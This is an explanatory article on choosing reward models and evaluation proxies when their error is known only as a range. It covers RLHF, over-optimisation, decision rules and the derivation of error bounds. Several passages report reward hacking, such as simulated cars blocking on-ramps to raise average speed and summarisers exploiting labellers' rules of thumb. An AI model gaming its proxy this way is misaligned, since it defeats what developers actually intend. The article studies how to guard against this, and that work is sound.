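# Choosing among AI reward and evaluation proxies when their error is known only as a range

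## The problem of choosing a proxy with an uncertain error

AI developers want responses that serve people well, but nobody can measure that directly across the enormous number of responses a training run produces. The quantity people care about is called the *true reward*, and developers train and judge their systems with a measurable stand-in for it, called a *proxy*. Proxies are also common outside computing. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, mentions test scores as a stand-in for education and GDP as a stand-in for welfare. Each is related to what matters but leaves part of it out.

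Every proxy is wrong by some amount. Often a developer can establish only a lower and an upper limit on how far the proxy may be from the true reward, called the *error range*. If a proxy gives a system 75 points out of 100 and its error is at most 5 points either way, the true reward lies between 70 and 80, but the developer doesn't know where. Choosing when only a range is known is an old problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and it has several competing answers.

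### From human comparisons to a training target

A language model turns a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, into a response. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to every response it might give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes what became the standard way of shaping a policy with human judgements. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-3, a model that continues text, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT.

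Developers first train the model to imitate responses that people have written. These examples are expensive, and qualities like tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so developers next collect comparisons. The survey takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A person asked who the South African president was. One model's reply was Jacob Zuma. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that its information might be out of date, and the person preferred the second reply. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

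The fitting usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward model's score therefore has no fixed zero, and a developer cannot compare the raw scores of two reward models to learn which one yields the better system.

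In the last step the reward model does the scoring that people did before. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. Developers normally restrain this with a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*: the model as it stood before optimisation, on whose outputs they measured the proxy's error. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

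r(x, y) − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and τ sets the price of that movement. A simpler procedure, best-of-N sampling, leaves the policy alone: the developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

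Both procedures select for high scores. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and strong selection finds both kinds. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy so far that its score rises while the true reward falls, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the term the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In place of the true reward they used a *gold reward*, a stronger scorer that also replaced human labellers in producing the training data for the proxy reward models. They optimised the policy against a proxy alone and used the gold reward to check the result. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the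 data at 90,000 examples, the curves changed so smoothly with the size of the reward model that the researchers could predict how high the gold reward would peak. Because the gold reward is itself a model, the experiment doesn't show how closely people's own judgement would follow the same curve.

Whether maximizing a flawed proxy does harm depends on the starting point as well as on the flaw. In a small example from Neth, the true reward is x + y, the proxy measures only x, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Maximizing the proxy brings x to about 4.25 and y to 0, for a true reward of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, with a true reward of 6, and a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a true reward of 4. The best attainable true reward is about 6.64.

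Labellers also make errors. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise text. The labellers rated the summaries very highly, but the models copied whole sentences from the input, and the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb the labellers relied on. A reward model that predicted those labellers' judgements perfectly would still have differed from the true reward.

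### Choosing among finished systems

Developers also use proxies after training, to compare or approve finished systems. Such a proxy is called an *evaluation measure*. For InstructGPT, the main measure was people's ratings of its responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, such human ratings remain the most trusted measure, but they are slow and expensive. Many benchmarks now rely partly or wholly on automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' responses.

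In the "arena" format, two systems respond to the same prompt and a human or automated judge picks the better response. Analysts can then rank the systems with the same Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models. Arenas also share the weaknesses of reward models, since a judge may be biased and a system that wins on one kind of prompt may lose on another. Neth also treats intelligence benchmarks as proxies, and therefore defends people who ask for a new benchmark when a system passes the old one without having the general ability it was meant to measure.

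People use reward models to train AI systems and evaluation measures to choose among existing ones. In both cases, they have to act on a score whose distance from the true reward is uncertain.

### Limits without probabilities

Decision theorists use *risk* for choices where the person choosing knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and *ambiguity* for choices where she knows only which outcomes are possible. Betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls involves risk, but if the urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, the bet involves ambiguity.

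In *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, the economist Charles Manski (1999) defines a problem in which a decision maker knows which actions are available, but knows only that the function giving each action its value belongs to some set of functions. Manski has in mind a physician choosing treatments or a judge deciding sentences, but a developer who knows a proxy's error only as a range is in the same position. Her set, the *uncertainty set*, contains every reward function that could be the true one given the proxy and its error range.

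One could try to remove the ambiguity by picking a plausible probability and computing averages. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows how fragile the result can be, using a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, a second pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The second bet has the highest average if the chance of heads is below 40%, the third if it is between 40% and two thirds, and the first if it is above two thirds. Each bet is therefore best somewhere in the known range, and the choice of probability determines the choice of bet. An error range is harder to handle than the coin because it contains no probabilities at all, whereas the coin's limits at least apply to one.

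### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

A developer may be choosing one proxy from a short list. For example, she may have several reward models and need to pick one to train a system on. Each has its own range of possible error.

A developer may already have settled on a proxy and be choosing a policy instead. Her options are all the policies the model could learn, and she wants one that does well under every true reward within the proxy's error range. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward model scores two responses to a prompt at 8 and 7, and that either score may be off by 2. She has to decide how much probability the policy should give each response. It could give all of it to the first, or some to the second in case the first is overrated.

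The problem of picking a policy under a partly known reward is older than today's language models. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) poses it for sequential decisions in general, with a feasible set of reward functions in place of a single one. Recent work differs in how it draws the uncertainty set:

- Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, admit every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits. Where the reference policy never goes, their condition sets no limit on how bad the true reward may be.
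- Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, admit, for each prompt, every set of true rewards within a distance δ of the learned scores. A small δ amounts to trusting the proxy, and a larger one obliges the policy to hedge. The developer commits to one policy before learning which of these rewards is the true one.

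Work of this second kind can show how to train cautiously on a given reward model without giving any reason to prefer that model to its rivals. Choosing a good proxy from the list also doesn't make the later training cautious. Requiring a policy to do well on every proxy in the list doesn't fully solve the problem either because, as Neth observes, all the proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

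### An example with three reward models

Suppose a developer can choose among three reward models, A, B and C. For each, the table gives limits on the true quality of the system trained on it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| Reward model | Current prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70–74 | 60–64 |
| B | 80–84 | 52–62 |
| C | 90–92 | 35–65 |

Current prompts resemble those on which the developer measured the proxies' errors, while shifted prompts differ from them and might come from new users or concern new tasks. A difference between the data used to measure a proxy's error and the data the proxy is later used on is called *distribution shift*. The ranges describe finished systems, so they already include any damage from over-optimisation. How a developer could obtain such ranges is a separate question. The developer has to choose a proxy before she knows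 which kind of prompt the system will receive, and any combination of values within the ranges is possible.

Some options can be eliminated without a decision rule. For example, a fourth reward model, D, might score 66–69 on current prompts and 50–58 on shifted ones. A's lowest scores, 70 and 60, are higher than D's highest, so there is no reason to choose D when A is available. Troffaes calls this interval dominance, meaning that one range lies entirely above another. Manski gives a slightly broader test, which eliminates an action if some other action is at least as good under every possible objective and better under at least one.

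A, B and C all remain candidates. If only current prompts mattered, C would be the best choice, because its lowest value of 90 exceeds B's highest of 84, and B's lowest exceeds A's highest. That order does not hold for shifted prompts, as the possible differences between each pair show.

| Difference in true quality | Current prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 6 to 14 | −12 to 2 |
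| C minus B | 6 to 12 | −27 to 13 |
| C minus A | 16 to 22 | −29 to 5 |

Every row contains both positive and negative values, so no option beats another throughout.

Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Troffaes considers bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so its average lies between 0.93 and 2.78. Another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its average lies between 1.12 and 2.80. The ranges almost coincide, but the same coin decides both bets, so their averages can be compared at each possible chance of heads, and the second is always higher. Reward models could be linked in this way if one unknown, such as how unusual the new prompts are, affected all the systems together. The reward-model example excludes such links by allowing every combination of values within the ranges.

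Elimination can also fail to remove anything. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that every decision rule passes the test in a class of problems where even unlimited data would narrow the quantity of interest only to a range. Manski holds that there is no unambiguously correct way to choose among the options that remain. A rule makes the choice possible by replacing the unknown objective with a known quantity and maximising that. The chooser still receives the value under the true objective, so even a clear rule can serve her badly.

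Four rules supply such a quantity:

- The *worst-case value rule*, or maximin, picks the option whose lowest possible true reward is highest.
- The *worst-case regret rule*, or minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where *regret* is how much less an option yields than the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances.
- A weighting rule puts probabilities or other weights on the values inside the ranges and picks the option with the highest weighted average.
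- A *compromise method* scores the options on several criteria and picks the one closest to an *ideal point*, the usually unattainable combination of the best score on every criterion.

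## Where error ranges come from and what they assert

The ranges for reward models A, B and C were given, but a real developer has to derive hers from measurements and assumptions. A statement such as "this proxy is off by at most half a point" can mean several things. It may limit the error on every response or only the average error, and these limits allow very different worst cases even when the number is the same.

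### Four forms of range

Let P(x, y) be the proxy's score for response y to prompt x, and T(x, y) the true reward. From here on, r stands for a correlation rather than a score. An error range can be:

- a limit on every response: |P(x, y) − T(x, y)| ≤ ε for all x and y
- a limit on the average error over the reference policy's outputs: E_ref |P(x, y) − T(x, y)| ≤ ε
- a range for the correlation between proxy and true reward over the same outputs: r_low ≤ corr_ref(P, T) ≤ r_high
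- a limit on the total error across all responses to one prompt: Σ_y |P(x, y) − T(x, y)| ≤ δ for each x

In this invented example, a prompt has 100 possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a 1% chance. The proxy's scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A concentrated policy always gives the top response, which scores 3. A spread-out policy picks at random among ten responses whose scores average 2. The table shows the lowest average true reward each policy could have.

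| What the developer knows | Concentrated policy | Spread-out policy |
|---|---|---|
| No response is off by more than 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Errors across all 100 responses total at most 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| The average error under the reference policy is at most 0.5 | −47 | −3 |
| The correlation under the reference policy is at least 0.9 | −1.44 | 0.83 |

Both policies lose at most 0.5 when the limit applies to the error on each response. If the limit is on the total error across responses instead, the spread-out policy loses at most 0.05, because it gives each response a 10% chance and the errors add up to at most 0.5.

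An average error of 0.5 over 100 equally likely responses allows a total error of 50, all of which may fall on the top response. More generally, Wang and colleagues show that if the average error is at most ε, a policy's true average score could be as low as its average proxy score minus ε times the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which the policy has raised a response's probability. That factor is 100 for the concentrated policy and 10 for the spread-out one.

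For correlations, Liu and colleagues, in their work on correlated proxies, give the worst case as

r · A − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − A²).

A is the policy's average proxy score in standard deviations, and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. χ² is 99 for the concentrated policy and 9 for the spread-out one. The formula as written here scales the true reward to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's outputs. Even when the correlation is 0.9, the response the proxy scores highest can be worse than the reference policy's average response.

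The concentrated policy has the better worst case in the first two rows of the table, and the spread-out policy has it in the last two. A developer therefore needs to know which form of range she has before she applies any rule. Measurements usually give her an average or a correlation, because she can check only a sample of responses. No sample can rule out one badly misjudged response among all those the model could write, so a useful limit on the error for every response has to rest partly on assumption.

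Error limits stated in points also need a fixed zero, which a reward model's scores lack. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, analysts therefore either normalise the scores or use only the model's rankings. A correlation doesn't depend on where the zero lies.

### Audits against human labels

The most direct way to measure a proxy's error is to compare its judgements with people's. Suppose people compare 400 pairs of responses, and the reward model prefers the same response as they do in 288 of them, or 72%. The standard error of that figure is

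√(0.72 × 0.28 / 400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 67.6% to 76.4%. If the developer repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals she computed this way would contain the agreement rate she would find with unlimited comparisons. The rest would miss it, so the interval is not a strict limit on that rate.

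This is a *sampling range*. It exists because the developer checked only 400 of the pairs, and it narrows with the square root of the number checked. If agreement stayed at 72%, an audit of 1,600 pairs would give a range of 69.8% to 74.2%, and an audit of 40,000 would give 71.6% to 72.4%.

An agreement rate is an average over the audited pairs, and it doesn't measure how many points the proxy is off by when it disagrees with the annotators. It also depends on the annotators themselves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an audit against fallible labels measures agreement with the annotator, not correctness. Analysts can correct for this if they know how often the annotators err and if, for a given true answer, the annotators' mistakes are independent of the automated judge's.

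Developers sometimes replace the annotators with a stronger model. Wang and colleagues do this to choose a starting value for their error limit, using the discrepancy between the proxy's scores and those of a held-out gold reward model on the initial policy's responses to a small set of prompts. The resulting limit describes the proxy's distance from another model rather than from the true reward. In their main experiment, the proxy agreed with the held-out model on 85.7% of pairs.

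Statisticians can also compute confidence bounds for a reward model's parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses such bounds in a cautious version of best-of-N sampling, which lowers the estimated rewards to allow for uncertainty before picking a response. The method's guarantee depends on how well the training data cover the best responses. The bounds account for error from limited data, but not for error from features that the reward model leaves out.

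### Missing and disputed labels

Suppose 10% of the items have no reliable label, perhaps because annotators skipped them or could not agree. On the other 90%, the proxy agrees with the labels 72% of the time. Those items contribute 0.9 × 72 = 64.8 percentage points to overall agreement. The unlabelled items could add anywhere from 0 to 10 points, so overall agreement lies between 64.8% and 74.8%.

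A larger sample of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. With a million items, the developer would know the 72% and the 10% almost exactly, but she would still have no labels for 100,000 items. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range, which can be called an *identification range*. The range shrinks if the developer resolves some of the disputed items or makes an assumption about them. Assuming that the proxy does equally well on the unlabelled items gives exactly 72%, but the labelled items provide no evidence for that assumption, and disputed items may well be harder.

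Real audits have both sampling error and missing labels. Suppose 40 of the 400 pairs in the first audit had lacked reliable labels, and agreement on the other 360 had been about 72%. The missing labels alone would give a range of 64.8% to 74.8%, and sampling error would widen it to roughly 60% to 79%. Auditing more pairs would narrow the range only towards 64.8% to 74.8%.

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in a job-training example. They use 14 randomised trials to bound the effect of a programme on young people in Germany. They assume that the effect there differs from the effect in any trial by at most a constant C times the difference between the two populations' characteristics. With C at 0.025, the value used in an earlier analysis, no single effect fell within the limits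 from every trial, so they raised C to 0.25. Larger trials would measure each effect more precisely but would not determine C.

Disputed labels can also distort the choice between automated judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) covers rating tasks that have no single correct label because the criteria are ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. The usual practice is to merge the ratings into one label per item and pick the judge that agrees most with those labels. In the paper's experiments, this practice sometimes selected judges that performed as much as 34% worse than those chosen by other methods.

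In the extreme case, there are no trustworthy labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what share of items truly has some property, such as being toxic, when only language models have labelled them. They allow the models' errors to depend on one another in any way, because models share training data and methods. Without outside information about the error rates, the range for the true share is 0 to 100%, however large the sample. Even if the models agree, their answers might have nothing to do with the truth, since they could all be responding to the same irrelevant feature.

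Outside calibration makes the range informative. Suppose an automated judge passes 70% of responses, and separate tests have established that it passes at least 90% of good responses and rejects at least 80% of bad ones. If θ is the share of good responses, then

- 0.9 × θ ≤ 0.70, so θ is at most 77.8%
- 0.70 ≤ θ + 0.2 × (1 − θ), so θ is at least 62.5%

Having the judge grade more responses would not narrow the range, because the tests give only minimum accuracies. If the two rates were exactly 90% and 80%, θ would be 71.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both rates from items graded by both people and the judge, and shows that the judge's raw pass rate is generally biased. It treats the human label as correct and assumes that any disagreement has already been resolved.

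Calibration labels can also miss whole kinds of cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the records of AI agents' work into 48 groups by length, type of task and intensity of tool use, and requires at least five labels for each outcome in a group. The groups that met this condition contained on average 20.9% of the cases of interest with 600 labels and 80.5% with 4,800. Extra labels narrow an identification range here because more groups then have enough labels.

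### Disagreement within an ensemble

Human labels are expensive, so developers often look for signs of error in the reward models instead. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard reward model outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty. A common remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same response. If their scores are 6, 7 and 8, a developer might take 6 to 8 as her range.

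Such a spread reflects only the errors on which the members differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when they make some of the same mistakes. If each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then the average score has an error variance of

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J),

while the expected disagreement among the members, measured as a variance, is

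σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

When reward models in an ensemble have correlated errors, their scores are closer together but their average is less accurate. Take five reward models, each with a typical error of 1 point. If their errors are uncorrelated, the models' scores typically differ from their average by about 0.89 points, and the average is off by about 0.45. With a correlation of 0.8, the scores differ from the average by only 0.4 points, but the average is off by about 0.92. A developer who relied on the spread would trust the second ensemble more, although its average is typically about twice as far from the truth.

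If five reward models all score a response 8, its true reward may be 8, or it may be 5 with every model overrating it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. If the outside measure is noisy, its noise cannot be distinguished from an error the models share, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

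Reward models often share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that different reward models tend to associate the same features with high reward, and that policies exploited these features to produce responses very unlike the training data. It suggests that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty for such responses. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of their own spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Ensembles still often reduce over-optimisation, but their spread estimates only part of the error and should not be treated as a limit on the total error.

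### Calibrated and conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled examples to build intervals that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes the simplest version for an automated judge. The developer sets aside some responses that people have rated and, for each one, records the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the human rating. With 99 such responses and a 90% target, she sorts the differences and takes the 90th smallest. If it is 1.2 points, she reports each new rating from the judge with a range of plus or minus 1.2.

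The method works even for an inaccurate judge, but the intervals are wider. It requires the new responses to be *exchangeable* with the rated ones, roughly as if someone had shuffled them all together before setting some aside. *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes that training can break this condition, because each update to the policy changes the responses it produces.

About one response in ten may fall outside a 90% conformal interval, possibly by a long way, so the interval is not a limit on every response. Selecting for high scores may favour exactly the responses that fall outside it. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested nine conformal methods and found that average coverage rose to the 90% target as the calibration set grew. Unlike the range from an audit, these intervals don't shrink to a point with more data, because they have to cover the judge's errors on individual responses.

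Conformal intervals can be too wide to use. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) applied eight conformal methods to LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model that judges responses to prompts containing images on a scale from 1 to 5. The intervals were meant to contain the correct rating 90% of the time. One method's intervals were 2.97 points wide and contained it 88.0% of the time. An interval of that width around a rating of 3 runs from about 1.5 to 4.5. Three other methods reached nearly 100% coverage, but their intervals were about 4 points wide, which is the whole scale, so they hardly distinguished one response from another.

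Researchers have begun to build such intervals into reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of rewards, calibrates an interval for each prompt and response, and gives less weight in training to responses with wide intervals. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates only a lower limit, for process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. A lower limit suits a developer who mainly worries that the proxy scores too high.

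### Expert estimates

When no suitable labels exist, for example because the product that will supply the prompts hasn't launched, the developer can use *expert elicitation*, which means asking experts for the lowest and highest error they consider plausible. This can address missing features and unfamiliar uses that no audit has covered, but the limits are only as good as the experts' judgement of their own uncertainty.

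Language models are poor at that judgement. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found that the confidence intervals they state are too narrow, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the intervals contained the true value too rarely. Both papers apply a conformal correction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals should be. For instance, if 90% of the known answers lie no more than 2 units beyond the stated limits, the analyst moves each limit outwards by about 2 units. A developer could test human experts in the same way on proxies she has already audited, but she would still have to assume that they judge the new proxy as well as they judged the old ones.

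## Guarding against the worst value

In the example with three reward models, each model has its lowest value on shifted prompts: 60 for A, 52 for B and 35 for C. The worst-case value rule picks A because its lowest value is the highest of the three.

Decision theorists associate the rule, also called maximin, with the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s built a general theory of statistical decisions around minimising the largest expected loss. Engineers and computer scientists call the same idea *robust optimisation*. They specify a set of possible values for each unknown and look for the decision whose worst result across that set is best.

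### The case for the rule

To use this rule, a developer needs only the lower limit of each range, so she doesn't have to invent probabilities. If she picks A and the ranges are right, the system's true quality is guaranteed to be at least 60 whichever prompts it receives. The guarantee would be only 52 for B and 35 for C. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) give the general condition for policies, which is that the worst-case value is a lower bound on true performance if the uncertainty set contains the true reward. A's guarantee also stays the same when someone adds a rival to the list or removes one.

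The common complaint that maximin treats the world as an opponent has less force for a developer choosing a proxy than for a farmer choosing a crop. The farmer's choice doesn't make bad weather more likely, so planning only for the worst season may seem paranoid. The developer's own training does make overrated responses more common, although it doesn't search for the worst possible error.

The guarantee depends on the lower limits being correct, and these are often the hardest numbers to establish. If C's lowest value on shifted prompts were 61 instead of 35, the rule would pick C. If the limits come from a 95% confidence interval, the guarantee fails whenever the true value falls outside that interval. The rule also uses only the lowest value, so C's lead of 16 to 22 points over A on current prompts does not affect the choice.

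### Error limits on individual responses

The same rule can guide the choice of a policy. Suppose the developer has an error limit κ(x, y) for each response y to a prompt x, so that the true reward lies within κ(x, y) of the proxy's score P(x, y). The limits are separate, so every response can have its lowest possible true reward, P(x, y) − κ(x, y), at the same time. Guarding against the worst value therefore amounts to ordinary training on the reduced scores. Ahmed and colleagues show that with the usual KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

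π_ref(y|x) · exp((P(x, y) − κ(x, y)) / τ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and τ is the price of moving away from it.

If κ is the same for every response, subtracting it from the scores changes nothing. The factor exp(−κ/τ) multiplies every response's weight equally and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change either, since the ranking stays the same.

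In the earlier example, a reward model scored two responses at 8 and 7, and either score could be off by 2. The first response is worth at least 6 and the second at least 5. A policy that gives the first response probability p has a lowest possible average of

6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p,

which is highest when p is 1. The rule therefore gives no reason to hedge between the two responses. It would give the same answer if the scores could be off by 20. A developer who discovers that her reward model is much less accurate than she thought, but equally so for every response, would train exactly the same policy as before. The lower guarantee would matter only if she compared it with something outside the problem, such as a minimum standard for release.

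When responses have different error limits, subtracting those limits from their scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose one response scores 0.9 with a possible error of 0.5, and another scores 0.7 with a possible error of 0.1. Their lowest possible true rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the rule ranks the second higher. If the reference policy gives each response a 50% probability and τ is 0.1, training on the raw scores raises the first response's probability to 88%, while training on the reduced scores lowers it to 12%.

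To use this, a developer needs limits that vary between responses for a good reason. Ahmed and colleagues derive theirs from the pattern of human comparisons. They treat the responses to a prompt as points in a network and link them according to how often annotators compared them. Responses with few comparisons get wide limits. These limits contain the true rewards with a probability the developer chooses, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds, rewards are bounded, and the comparisons connect all the responses. The limits account for scarce data but would not widen to reflect a mistake that most annotators share.

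There is still little evidence for the method. Ahmed and colleagues adapted Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a small simulated grid with safe and risky actions, their cautious version earned 0.609, against 0.570 for the standard one, when they doubled the randomness of the environment, and it broke 73% fewer constraints. They also tried a simpler form of reweighting on a half-billion-parameter language model, but the model's agreement with human preferences stayed at 58%.

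### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

There may be no useful limit on the error that holds for every response. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward can be arbitrarily far apart in some situations. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic the two go together. But when the researchers trained the automated cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The proxy's error grows the longer those cars wait, so no fixed limit covers it.

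Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. This base policy serves as the reference policy. They define *reward hacking* as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This is a natural threshold for the developer, because if the optimised policy does worse than the base policy, she would have been better off leaving the system alone. A policy can be far from the best possible one and still not count as reward hacking. Requiring a positive correlation also excludes functions that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

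The researchers tested the definition in five simulated settings: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a robot that waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on human preferences. In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestrained optimisation of the proxy reduced the true reward to below the base policy's level. In the language-model setting, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward in that setting, so the result has the same weakness as other experiments that use a gold reward.

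### The worst reward for a given correlation

Liu and colleagues apply the worst-case value rule to the set of all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy.

They first normalise the proxy. From each score they subtract the reference policy's average score, and they divide the result by the standard deviation of its scores. The normalised proxy P̂ then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's outputs. The uncertainty set contains every true reward T that satisfies

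E_ref[P̂ · (T − M)/V] = r.

E_ref is an average over the reference policy's outputs, and M and V are the average and standard deviation of T over the same outputs. The values of M and V don't affect which policy is best, so Liu and colleagues set them to 0 and 1. A result of 0.2 then means a true reward one fifth of a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

The constraint concerns the reference policy's outputs, but the developer cares about the new policy π, which gives the same responses different probabilities. Liu and colleagues connect the two with a *change of measure*. They use the ratio

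L(x, y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

the factor by which the new policy has changed a response's probability. Weighting each of the reference policy's outputs by L turns an average over the old policy into an average over the new one:

E_π[T] = E_ref[L · T].

The constraint and the objective now use the same outputs. For a system that acts over many steps, the method replaces a response's probability with the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, the ratio of occupancy measures equals the ratio of response probabilities.

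The remaining task is to find the worst T, which is easier after splitting both T and L into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. T has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r with the proxy, so its first part has size r and its remainder has size √(1 − r²). The first part of L has size A, the new policy's average normalised proxy score. Its remainder has size √(χ² − A²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of L over the reference policy's outputs.

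The first parts contribute r · A to the new policy's true reward, whatever T is. The contribution of the remainders depends on how they line up, and the constraint says nothing about that. It is lowest when they point in exactly opposite directions. This is where the worst-case formula used earlier for correlations comes from. Liu and colleagues state it as a theorem: if the true reward is in the set, the new policy's gain over the reference policy is at least

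r · A − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − A²).

The theorem covers only policies whose responses the reference policy could also give. The formula gives the actual minimum over the set, so no better guarantee is possible from the correlation alone.

The second term subtracts A² from χ² because, once r is known, the true gain is uncertain only because of changes in probability that the proxy's scores don't account for. If a policy changes the probability of every response exactly in proportion to the response's normalised score, then χ² equals A², the second term is zero, and the true gain is r · A under every reward in the set.

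### Entering a range for the correlation

Suppose training has produced a policy with A = 1.5 and χ² = 3. The second square root is √(3 − 2.25), or about 0.87. If r is 0.6, the guaranteed gain is

0.6 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.87 ≈ 0.21.

At r = 0.8 the guarantee rises to 0.68. At r = 0.4 it is −0.19, so the policy could be worse than the one the developer started with.

A developer who knows only that r lies between 0.4 and 0.8 has to enter 0.4. Entering the midpoint, 0.6, would give her a guarantee of 0.21, but the true reward's correlation could be 0.4, and under the worst reward with that correlation the policy loses 0.19. Using the lower end is right for any policy with a higher average proxy score than the reference policy, which trained policies normally have. Liu and colleagues warn that for policies that score below the reference policy, a higher correlation doesn't always improve the worst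 case.

Setting the guarantee to zero gives the correlation at which it changes sign:

r = √(1 − A²/χ²).

For the policy above, this is exactly 0.5. The ratio A²/χ² measures how much of the policy's movement the proxy accounts for, so a policy that has moved a long way for a modest gain in score needs a very accurate proxy. In the earlier example with 100 responses, the policy that always gave the top response had A = 3 and χ² = 99, so it would need a correlation above 0.95. The policy that picked among ten responses had A = 2 and χ² = 9, so it would need only about 0.75.

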